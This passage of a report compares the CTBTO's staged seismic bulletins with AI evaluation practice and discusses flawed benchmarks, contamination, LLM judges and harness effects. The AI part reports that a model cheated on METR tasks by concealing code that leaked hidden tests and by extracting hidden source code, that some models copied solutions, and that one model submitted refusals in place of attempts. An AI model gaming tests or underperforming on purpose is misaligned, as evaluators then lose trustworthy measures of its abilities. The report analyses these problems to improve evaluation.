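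It is less certain how far these results apply elsewhere, because the overlapping waves after a magnitude 8 earthquake are about the worst condition the IDC faces, and most days are very different. The team found a similar ratio in a small North Atlantic sequence, with 26 new events beside 38 in the REB. It expects the method to enlarge the REB worldwide by a factor of 1.5 to 2, but that extrapolates from only a few earthquake sequences. The team also tested its own method, and does not describe a blind check in which analysts judged real and invented candidates without knowing which were which. However, the analysts may have been too strict. They rejected events whose signals they could not see in the normal display, and the team believes that many of those events were real.

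The study also predates the analysts' use of NET-VISA. The gap may be smaller now, but the 2024 comparison can't show this, because the baseline did not come from a search with templates.

The method needs an earlier event nearby, but this rarely matters for ordinary earthquakes. *Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (Bobrov, Kitov and Zerbo, 2012) examined about 250,000 shallow events in the REB and found that 98.6% had another event within 50 km. But a first explosion at a new site far from any earthquake zone would have no such neighbour, and the Sumatra study does not estimate how often the REB would miss an event like that.

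### North Korea's first test in SEL1 and the REB

On 9 October 2006 the system processed a real nuclear test. In *North Korea*, Pearce, who then headed the IDC's monitoring and data analysis section, describes how the event passed through the lists.

| | SEL1 | REB |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | Within two hours | Late on 11 October |
| Stations | More than ten primary stations | One more primary station and a range of auxiliary stations |
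| Error ellipse | Close to 2,500 km² | Less than 1,000 km² |
| Review | None | By analysts |

The IDC brought the REB forward because so many governments were interested. Circles with the same sizes as the two areas would have radii of about 28 km and less than 18 km. The smaller area was also within the treaty's limit of 1,000 km² for an on-site inspection. The REB gave a body-wave magnitude of 4.1 and placed the event at the surface. The IDC does this by convention when the data allow a shallow source but do not determine the depth.

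The review was hardly needed to establish that an event had occurred, because more than ten primary stations had recorded it, far above the minimum for any list. Israelsson found that the automatic lists of the two centres agreed on over 90% of events with more than five defining arrivals, while most entries had only about three. The 50% precision of SEL3 is therefore an average over many weak events and a few strong ones, and a government that saw this entry in SEL1 had good reason to trust it. The REB added a better location and confirmation from people who had looked at the recordings.

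Pearce attributes the smaller ellipse to the additional stations and the analysts' work together, without saying how much each contributed. Either alone could explain the reduction. In a simplified calculation, an ellipse's area is proportional to the square of the timing uncertainty and inversely proportional to the number of equally good, well-spread stations. Reducing the uncertainty from 1.1 to 0.7 seconds would alone make the ellipse about 2.5 times smaller, as would increasing the number of stations from 10 to 25. The SEL3 ellipse would help separate the two effects, since SEL3 normally includes the auxiliary data but no human corrections, but Pearce does not give it.

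The 2005 comparison by Kebede and Koch comes closer to isolating the effect of the review, because it starts from SEL3. Fewer than 40% of the shared events had an ellipse of 5,000 km² or less in SEL3, compared with more than 65% in the LEB. The software already had most of the same recordings, so much of this improvement probably came from the analysts, who corrected arrival times and added waves the software had missed. The ellipse grew in about 12% of cases, which can also be an improvement if the analyst removed a wrong arrival that had made the location look more certain than it was.

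## Setting the deadline for review and acting before it

The IDC aims to issue the REB within ten days while it operates provisionally, and within two days once the treaty is in force. Qorbani and colleagues gave both targets in 2023, and CTBTO's *2011 Annual Report* (2022) had already given them.

In April 2008, analysts took four to six days, according to CTBTO. No figure for 2025 or 2026 seems to be public. The IDC probably meets the ten-day target most of the time, because Qorbani and colleagues write that it often brings in outside helpers to deliver on time. After North Korea's first test in 2006, it reviewed one day's data in about two days, though doing so every day would be much harder.

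### Where the two days come from

Once the treaty is in force, a State can request an on-site inspection. A team of up to 40 inspectors may stay in the field for up to 130 days, according to CTBTO's report for 2011. Coyne and colleagues write that the timetable for these inspections helped determine how quickly IMS data and IDC products have to be available.

Inspectors need to arrive early because some of the evidence fades. The small aftershocks around an explosion die away, and xenon-133, a radioactive gas that may seep out of the ground, decays by half every 5.2 days. An eight-day delay leaves only about a third of the xenon-133 the team would otherwise have found.

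Article IV of the treaty, which CTBTO publishes, sets these limits:

- The Director-General passes the request to the State concerned within six hours and asks it for an explanation, which it must give within 72 hours.
- The Executive Council, which has 51 members, decides within 96 hours of receiving the request. Approval takes at least 30 votes.
- The team arrives in the country within six days of the request.

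The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* also requires each country to choose its points of entry so that a team can reach any inspection area from at least one of them within 24 hours.

All the time limits are counted from the request, so the State that makes it decides when they begin. The table compares a State that acts on SEL3 with one that waits for the REB. The times for the Council and the team are the latest that the treaty allows.

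| Time after the event | IDC product | Request based on SEL3 | Request based on the REB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | SEL1 | | |
| 4 hours | SEL2 | | |
| 6 hours | SEL3 | State sends request | |
| 2 days | REB, with the treaty in force | | State sends request |
| 2 days and 2 hours | Screened bulletin | | |
| 4¼ days | | Council decides | |
| 6 days | | | Council decides |
| 6¼ days | | Team arrives | |
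| 8 days | | | Team arrives |
| 10 days | REB, at today's target | | |

The ten-day review target is workable only while nobody can request an inspection. If the Council received a request based on SEL3 and review took ten days, it would vote without the REB, and the inspectors would arrive almost four days before the REB came out. If review took two days, the Council would have the REB for more than two days before it had to vote.

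A State can request an inspection without the REB. According to the American commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, a request can rest on IMS data, on a State's own technical means such as satellites, or on both. Choosing where to look is harder. The treaty limits the inspection area to 1,000 km² and its length to 50 km in any direction. In 2006, the error ellipse in SEL1 covered about 2,500 km², so a State with no other evidence would have had to leave out 60% of it. Even an ellipse under the area limit can be too long. One that is 80 km long and 15 km wide covers about 940 km², but no permitted area could cover its full length.

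A State can also ask for an explanation before it requests an inspection. The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (NUS Centre for International Law, 1996) places consultation and clarification ahead of inspections and gives a State 48 hours to answer a direct question. A government that asked based on SEL3 would get its answer at about the same time as the REB and could compare the two.

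### Why two days is hard

Analysts will eventually miss any deadline unless they can get through a day's data in a day. In 2023 the IDC's analysts could not do this alone. Qorbani and colleagues assign 55% of the workload to associate analysts and 25% to lead analysts. The rest, at least 20%, exceeds the unit's capacity and often requires two outside helpers. Without help, analysts who completed 80% of a day's work each day would fall another day behind every five days. A review that started two days behind would be ten days behind after 40 days.

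The number of events in the REB explains little of the recent growth in work. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, show that the REB has contained between about 34,000 and 39,000 events a year since 2009, apart from 2011. But the number of stations contributing to the REB rose from 165 in 2009 to 208 in 2024, so analysts now have more recordings to check for each event. The LEB has grown faster than the REB, and its weakest events can take as much judgement as the strong ones. Qorbani and colleagues add that infrasound takes considerable analysis time. Over the same years, the number of analysts has increased only slightly.

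The deadline also depends on working hours. CTBTO's report for 2011 states that the organisation did not operate around the clock during provisional operation. If analysts work only on weekdays, SEL3 for an event on Friday evening is ready by midnight, but they don't open it until Monday morning, more than 60 hours after the event. A two-day deadline would therefore require analysts to work every weekend, and probably a second shift.

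A faster review could also be worse. In the September 2024 trial, part of the IDC's preparations for entry into force, the REB missed its target of matching 98% of the baseline events. The results Saragiotis and colleagues published cover accuracy but not how long the analysts took. With a shorter deadline and the same staff, analysts would probably cut back first on manual scanning, because it has no set endpoint, and the REB would then miss more small events.

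### What a great earthquake does to the queue

CTBTO's *One year after Fukushima* reports about 10,000 detected aftershocks from the earthquake off Japan on 11 March 2011, including 800 on the first day. The REB had averaged about 104 events a day in 2010, so the first day's aftershocks equalled nearly eight days of normal entries. The aftershocks continued for three months at an average of about 110 a day, which would roughly double the normal load. A team with no spare capacity would end those three months with about another three months of work waiting.

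CTBTO called the episode a stress test. Its staff "made a major effort to manage the workload". CTBTO concluded that it needed special arrangements for such periods and better seismic tools. Its report for 2011 describes the analysis as timely but gives no figure for the REB's delay.

Villagrán and colleagues list 44,761 REB events for 2011, about 7,000 more than the average of 2010 and 2012. The increase is smaller than the number of aftershocks. Many aftershocks were probably too weak for the REB, but the analysts may also have had less time to look for small events elsewhere in the world.

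Analysts never fully cleared the backlog from the Sumatra earthquake of December 2004. Villagrán and colleagues, whose bulletin statistics run to December 2024, still mark some of the 2005 aftershocks as "pending analysis". The REB for 2005 has 26,852 events, fewer than the 27,574 for 2006, although the aftershocks should have made 2005 much busier. The network grew a little between the two years, but this can hardly explain the whole difference. Screening records are also missing for 1 to 6 January and 30 January to 8 February 2005, possibly because of the backlog.

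The gap means that the REB for early 2005 may show no event at a given place near Sumatra because no analyst ever looked at the signals.

### Ways to shorten the wait

Hiring more analysts would be the simplest remedy, but money is short. CTBTO reports that the States that fund the Preparatory Commission adopted a budget with zero nominal growth for 2026 and 2027, so the total will not rise even to match inflation. The same budget must also pay to replace ageing stations. Permanent staff are also an expensive way to prepare for a great earthquake, because enough analysts to handle 800 aftershocks in a day would have too little to do in most years. A reserve of trained people at national data centres would suit such peaks better, if they practised the IDC's procedures beforehand.

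Moving to NET-VISA as the starting point is meant to give analysts a better automatic list, with fewer entries to repair or delete. In *Recovery of the largest aftershock sequences using waveform cross correlation*, Kitov and Saragiotis tested template-matching software that lists only events meeting the full criteria for the REB. They tried it on four aftershock sequences, using events from either the REB or SEL3 as templates.

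The choice of templates affects how soon the software can help. Early aftershocks in the REB make better templates because analysts have checked them, but using them means waiting for the review that the software is meant to speed up. SEL3 is available after six hours, but a false entry used as a template may cause the software to detect more false events. Better detection can also add to the analysts' work. In the 2012 Sumatra study, the search produced more candidates than the analysts had time to examine.

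The IDC could raise the minimum for the REB instead. Leaving out every event below magnitude 3.5 would remove about a third of the entries, all of them too small for the screening tests. But it would save less than a third of the work, because an analyst has to locate an event before its magnitude is reliable. It would also weaken the bulletin at the magnitudes where a violator is most likely to test. Saragiotis and colleagues note that a magnitude of 3.5 can correspond to an unconcealed explosion of about 100 tonnes in hard rock, and a decoupled explosion of the same magnitude could be larger. A milder change would be to review events that seem too weak for the REB only after it is published. This also carries some risk, because one more arrival can be enough for an event to qualify.

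The IDC could also review urgent events first, as it effectively did in October 2006 by bringing forward the REB for the whole day. It might issue reviewed entries within two days for events near known test sites or in places with few earthquakes, and complete the bulletin later. This is probably the only change that could get a suspicious event reviewed within the two-day limit without much new money. Its serious weakness is that analysts would choose the urgent events from an automatic list, so an explosion that the software had missed would get no priority.

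Someone also has to decide which places are suspicious, which is politically difficult because the IDC's products are not supposed to prejudge any event. Letting any signatory ask for an early review would avoid this problem. The Protocol already provides for something similar in expert technical analysis, a detailed study of one event at a State's request. In 2025 the IDC was still preparing the analysis software, which will compare a new event with past ones and help describe the movement at its source.

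### What a State can do with each list

Pearce writes that the IDC issues SEL1 day and night for each 20-minute interval. The list contains well over 100 events a day, many of which will not survive review, so a government can't treat every entry as an alarm. But it can take steps that do little harm if the entry turns out to be false. A duty officer can check how many stations contributed, alert the national data centre, and request recordings from the nearest IMS stations and from any the country runs itself. An entry from ten stations, like the one in 2006, justifies waking people up, but one from two arrays in an earthquake zone usually doesn't.

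By the time SEL3 comes out, the national data centre can do its own analysis. It can recalculate the location with wave speeds measured in that region, read the arrivals by hand and compare the recordings with those of earlier earthquakes. For a single event, it may well finish before the IDC's analysts. The government can direct satellites at the area and privately ask the other State what happened.

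It makes sense to start modelling the winds at this stage too. According to CTBTO's 2008 account, radioactive material can take up to two weeks to reach a station, and collecting and measuring a sample takes another two or three days. Xenon-133 was detected at Yellowknife in Canada, some 7,500 km away, 12 days after North Korea's 2006 test, according to Scoop's *Analysis Of The Announced DPRK Nuclear Test*. Wind models can show which stations a release would reach and when, as they did for the radioactivity from Fukushima in 2011, so analysts know which samples to examine most closely.

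A government should normally wait for the REB before making a formal accusation. Every other signatory will then have the same reviewed entry, so governments can argue about what the event was instead of whether it happened. A government with its own strong evidence may have reason to act earlier, especially if it wants inspectors on site while xenon remains. But when the United States accused China in February 2026, it relied on signals that had never qualified for the REB, so other governments had no reviewed entry to compare with its claim.

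Statements made too early are hard to take back. On 5 October 2024, two earthquakes in Iran's Semnan province set off rumours of a nuclear test, at a time of conflict between Iran and Israel. The Morning Standard's *Global N-monitoring system transparent* (2024) reports that the CTBTO promptly refuted them. There is no sign that the rumours came from a government's reading of SEL1 or SEL3, so the case is weak evidence about the danger of unreviewed lists. It does show how quickly people can mistake an ordinary earthquake for a nuclear test when they already expect one. The CTBTO itself had to add to its first statement on the alleged Chinese test within days of issuing it.

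### The screened bulletin

The last product in the sequence, the screened bulletin, is automatic again. In 2006 it followed the REB by two hours, and Villagrán and colleagues describe screening as starting immediately after the REB's release.

The software does not recheck the depth and magnitude it takes from the analysts, so a wrong depth can lead it to remove a real explosion. One of the IDC's screening tests, which compares P and S waves at nearby stations, could cause the same error. The software still calculates that test's score, but the IDC leaves it out of the result under a decision made at the 49th session of Working Group B.

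Few governments seem to rely on the screened bulletin. Villagrán and colleagues count 117 e-mail subscriptions to the REB and 15 to the screened version. Some users may instead download the screened version from the IDC's website, and well-equipped data centres may prefer their own tests. Others may never have learned to use it, since the IDC's training courses for national data centres do not cover screening.

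## Checking first scores in AI evaluations

In AI evaluation, as at the IDC, software produces the first result and people may check it later. The unchecked score is a **preliminary result**. It becomes a **confirmed result** once people have checked the tasks, the grading and the records of the runs.

In several cases from 2026, such checks greatly changed a score or cast doubt on its meaning. These cases became public because something was wrong, so they show how much a score can change but can't be used to estimate a general error rate for AI evaluations.

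### How an evaluation produces a score

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a method for grading them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source software projects. Each task comes from a problem report that programmers have already resolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. An automatic grader then runs two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other passes both before and after a correct fix, so a failure there means the model has broken something else. The model solves a task only if every test passes, and its score is the share of tasks it solves.

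Each attempt at a task is a **run**. A program called the **harness** connects the model to the task, returns the results of the model's actions and controls how much of the earlier work the model can still see. The record of a run is its **transcript**. If a grader only tests the finished code and doesn't use the transcript, its score doesn't show whether the model worked out a fix or found it somewhere.

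Some scores need a further calculation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports a **time horizon**, which is the length of task that a model should complete half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. METR (2026) warns that this is not how long the model can work independently. METR (2026) describes the calculation in a post on its modelling assumptions. Each model attempts about 230 tasks, typically eight times each, and software fits a curve to the results:

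chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task length, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the curve predicts success on 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

### Flawed tasks

SWE-bench Verified was itself the product of a review. In 2024, software engineers checked 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, with three people reviewing each task independently, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 of these, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the flaws they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82:

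- 49 had tests that were too narrow and rejected correct fixes over details the report never mentioned.
- 26 had tests that also checked for things the report did not ask for.
- 7 had other problems.

One task asks the model to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data to expect. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another task, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

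The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be flawed.

Those flaws should hold scores down, but some models passed the flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the report didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about it from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the report for certain tasks, so their training data had included at least some of the material, a problem called **contamination**. Contamination raises a score without any gain in skill, while a narrow test lowers the score of a model that has the skill. Because the two errors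 partly cancel, the total can look believable even when both are large.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement, and withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

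An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, a researcher made the final decision, and this review found 200 broken tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken. The two reviews agreed on 74% of the flaw categories that the agents had reported. OpenAI does not describe a similar review of the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so the true number of broken tasks may be higher.

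If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so they cannot all be impossible. Some have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. This was the label the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Copying may explain other passes. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

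The research organisation Epoch AI found even more errors in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by experts. A model answers each problem by submitting a short program and gets one point if the program returns the correct answer. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid, but held back corrected scores until after a thorough human review.

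The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems:

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch announced that scores rose across the board and rankings stayed broadly similar, as reproduced in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old scores were therefore nearly as good for choosing between models, but too low for judging how close AI was to research mathematics.

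A smaller correction in January shows why some errors take more work to fix. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records faults in two problems. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch regraded the existing answers, and five model versions gained credit. The other was in the problem statement. Models had answered the wrong question, so Epoch had to run the problem again. It did this only for models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and two of them solved the corrected problem.

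### Runs in which the model cheats

Even when the tasks are sound, the score can depend on how the evaluator treats cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

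METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR considers none of them robust.

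Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may hide a real ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Excluding cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

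Closer reading of the transcripts can confirm that a model cheated and may reveal cases that the first check missed, but it can't show what the model would have done without the shortcut. To find that out, someone has to remove the shortcut and run the task again. METR instead used the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. It did so under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

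### Mistakes in the analysis

METR's correction of March 2026 left every run and grade as it was. The software that fitted the curve contained an extra term, which penalised steep slopes:

quantity to maximise = 10 × fit − β²

The penalty made every curve a little too flat. This raises a strong model's time horizon, because the model still passes many of the longest tasks and its curve reaches 50% only beyond most of the data. Suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, the curve falls to 50% at about 10 hours, but with a slope of 0.5 it gets there at 16 hours. Removing the effect of the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

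METR then tried other reasonable choices in estimating the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which was 11 hours and 59 minutes after correction. Using only METR's private tasks lowered the estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes. METR attributes the drop mostly to a few public research tasks on which the model did very well, apparently without cheating or having memorised them.

Changing every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success lowered the horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though it improved the model's record. Occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve. Without them, it dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

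The task lengths are also uncertain. METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. By its analysis, 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

The 20% mistake was modest by comparison. METR's published intervals already often extended to half or double the central estimate. The mistake would have misled readers very little if they took the intervals seriously, but it could have misled those who ranked two close models by their central estimates.

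### Two harnesses, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for one model, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

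| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores differ by 37 percentage points, but they come from different effort settings. At maximum effort for both, the gap is 36 points. The harness affects the score far more than the effort setting does with the Provider Adapter, where all the scores are within about three points of each other.

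OpenAI had raised the issue in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. The model had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, so its test alone would be weak evidence. ARC Prize's later results, which include games outside the public set, make the explanation much more convincing.

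Both scores are valid. The Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the tools its maker built for it. It is a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should have been compared with Astra's Standard score of 62.7%.

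### Automatic graders compared with people

The most informative comparison of an automatic grader with human review again uses SWE-bench Verified. METR (2026) asked four programmers who maintain three of the benchmark's software projects to review 296 fixes written by AI. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each fix into their project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

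They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had previously accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% scores 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, and roughly half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests would not have been accepted. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, which the tests don't measure. The gap therefore combines grading errors with a difference in standards. METR points out that a human programmer would usually get comments and a second try. The newest model in the study is from 2025, so the gap for current models may differ.

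The maintainers also checked 31 fixes that had failed the tests, to see whether any were valid. These covered 27 problem reports, and the grader had rejected a valid fix for only one of them. OpenAI's 59.4% is not directly comparable, because OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing. A task can also have a flawed test even if the fix that failed it was wrong.

When no fixed test can decide, evaluators often use another language model as the grader, or **judge**. Among recent benchmarks, *EVIDENT* (2026) reports 91.3% agreement between its judge and people on 126 runs, *iPrefBench* (2026) reports 95.7% on individual criteria from 100 runs, and *STALE* (2026) reports 95.8% on 240 short answers.

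Raw agreement can flatter a judge. If 90% of runs succeed, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 0 when judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The three judges scored high, at 0.86, 0.89 and 0.92. But the developers were checking their own judges on their own tasks, so other judges may do worse.

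People sometimes disagree too. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 runs by phone agents as successes or failures. Two to four students labelled each run, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. A judge that matches people 91% of the time may therefore be about as reliable as one more person.

A good judge's errors can also cancel out in the average. In *iOSWorld* (2026), the judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 148 criteria across 128 runs. The judge was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69, so correcting these errors would hardly change the average score. But individual grades matter more than the average when a capability is important even if a model shows it only once.

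How often a judge agrees with people depends heavily on the input it receives. *EVIDENT*'s judge agreed with people on 58% to 72% of runs, depending on run length, when it received raw screenshots. Agreement rose to between 89% and 97% when another step first extracted the relevant evidence.

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate on matching clean runs, as *trajectory-judge* (2026) shows. The experiment inserted known faults into correct runs, including four types that left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these four types of fault. It could not see the faults, and it flagged the matching clean runs equally often. When told to check each step, the same model found all of these faults and raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs.

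Software can also search transcripts for flaws in the benchmark itself. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built scanners for leaked answers, broken tools, unclear answer formats and tasks that a model can pass by guessing. They compared the scanners with human labels on 742 transcripts from benchmarks or tasks held back for testing. The scanners found real problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that random manual checks would probably have missed, but they also missed cases. Their performance varied a lot between benchmarks and types of flaw. The human reviewers could see the scanners' output while labelling, which may have increased the agreement between the two.

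Mohl and colleagues also calculate how many transcripts someone has to read to rule out a common flaw. If 5% of transcripts contain it and a reviewer notices 80% of cases, the chance of finding none in 75 transcripts is:

(1 − 0.05 × 0.8)^75 ≈ 5%

For a scanner that detects only half the cases, the number rises to about 120. That number is manageable for one benchmark and one model, but the check rules out only flaws that affect at least one transcript in 20. A rarer flaw could still determine the result for a single important task.

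### False findings and hidden capabilities

An error in a first score can make a model seem to have an ability it lacks or hide one it has. In a safety test, this may raise a false alarm or let a dangerous ability go unnoticed.

| Error | Usual effect | What a correction needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too strict | Hides a capability | Better tests, then regrading |
| Wrong reference answer | Hides a capability | The right answer, then regrading |
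| Tests too weak | Creates a false finding | Better tests, then regrading |
| Solutions seen in training | Creates a false finding | New tasks and new runs |
| Cheating that counts as success | Creates a false finding | Transcript review, then new runs |
| Cheating that counts as failure | May hide a capability | New runs with the shortcut closed |
| Broken tools or a restrictive harness | Hides a capability | New runs |
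| Mistake in the analysis | Either | Recalculation |

Transcripts can reveal capabilities that a score does not show. Mohl and colleagues cite work at the UK AI Security Institute in which a model submitted a refusal as its answer to about 30% of its tasks. A grader would normally count those refusals as failures, although the model had never tried the tasks.

Audits often start from failures, so they are more likely to find hidden capabilities than scores that are too high. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks in its first audit because o3 kept failing them, and it investigated ARC-AGI-3 because its models' scores looked too low. A company may give less scrutiny to a surprisingly high score for its own model. The incentive is reversed in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a high score may delay a release.

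## Designing a staged release of AI evaluation results

A body that tests AI models for several governments could release its results in stages, as the IDC does, with a preliminary result within days and a confirmed one some weeks later. Governments could then take modest precautions early without treating an unchecked score as final.

### Proposals that borrow from nuclear verification

Researchers have often drawn on arms control for AI governance, but usually to verify something other than test results. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) focuses on AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves for future work how an international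 authority could check that countries carry out required evaluations.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) make the proposal closest to the CTBTO, a new treaty organisation with a permanent network to monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. An anomaly in those data could automatically trigger an on-site inspection, so no State would have to accuse another. However, the proposal does not cover how to release the results of model tests.

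About 400 scientists called in October 2026 for an international body that would keep a registry of serious AI security incidents and eventually make it public, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). That would delay publication, but neither this proposal nor the others would separate preliminary results from confirmed ones. The design below is therefore this report's own, and nobody has tested it.

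The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science could host a trial. It has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. It completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Any such body would need access to the models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the American government had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until American authorities judged them secure. Britain's AI minister announced in October 2026 that the country's AI Security Institute would have early access after all. The CTBTO's supply of data is more reliable. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 but still runs its stations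 and sends their data to Vienna, as Robert Floyd says in an interview by Chernenko, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*.

### The three releases

Suppose the body has 200 tests, each for one ability, such as breaking into a certain kind of network. Before testing, it records the exact model version, the harness, the tools and the limits on each run. It then issues three releases.

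| | First list | Follow-up list | Reviewed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | Day 2 | Day 7 | Day 28 |
| What the body runs | All 200 tests, ten runs each | 90 more runs of each flagged test and of a few unflagged ones, some with new tasks and a second harness | Any reruns the reviewers ask for |
| Who checks | Nobody; software grades the runs and marks broken ones | AI agents, which search the transcripts for cheating, refusals and faulty tasks | Two people for each flag, working separately, and others who search the unflagged results |
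| Who receives it | One named office in each State, and the developer | The same | The same, plus a public summary |
| Label | Preliminary, unchecked | Preliminary, repeated | Confirmed, not confirmed or undetermined |
| What it permits | More tests and private questions to the developer | Precautions that are easy to reverse, such as tighter access or a delayed release | Public statements and decisions under each State's own law |

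The days are placeholders until a trial shows how long the work takes. Precautions based on the follow-up list would lapse on day 28 unless the reviewers had confirmed the flag or the States had agreed to extend them. Without this time limit, a backlog of reviews could make precautions based on an unchecked result permanent.

The label "undetermined" is for cases that more reading can't settle, such as a test on which the model cheated in every run.

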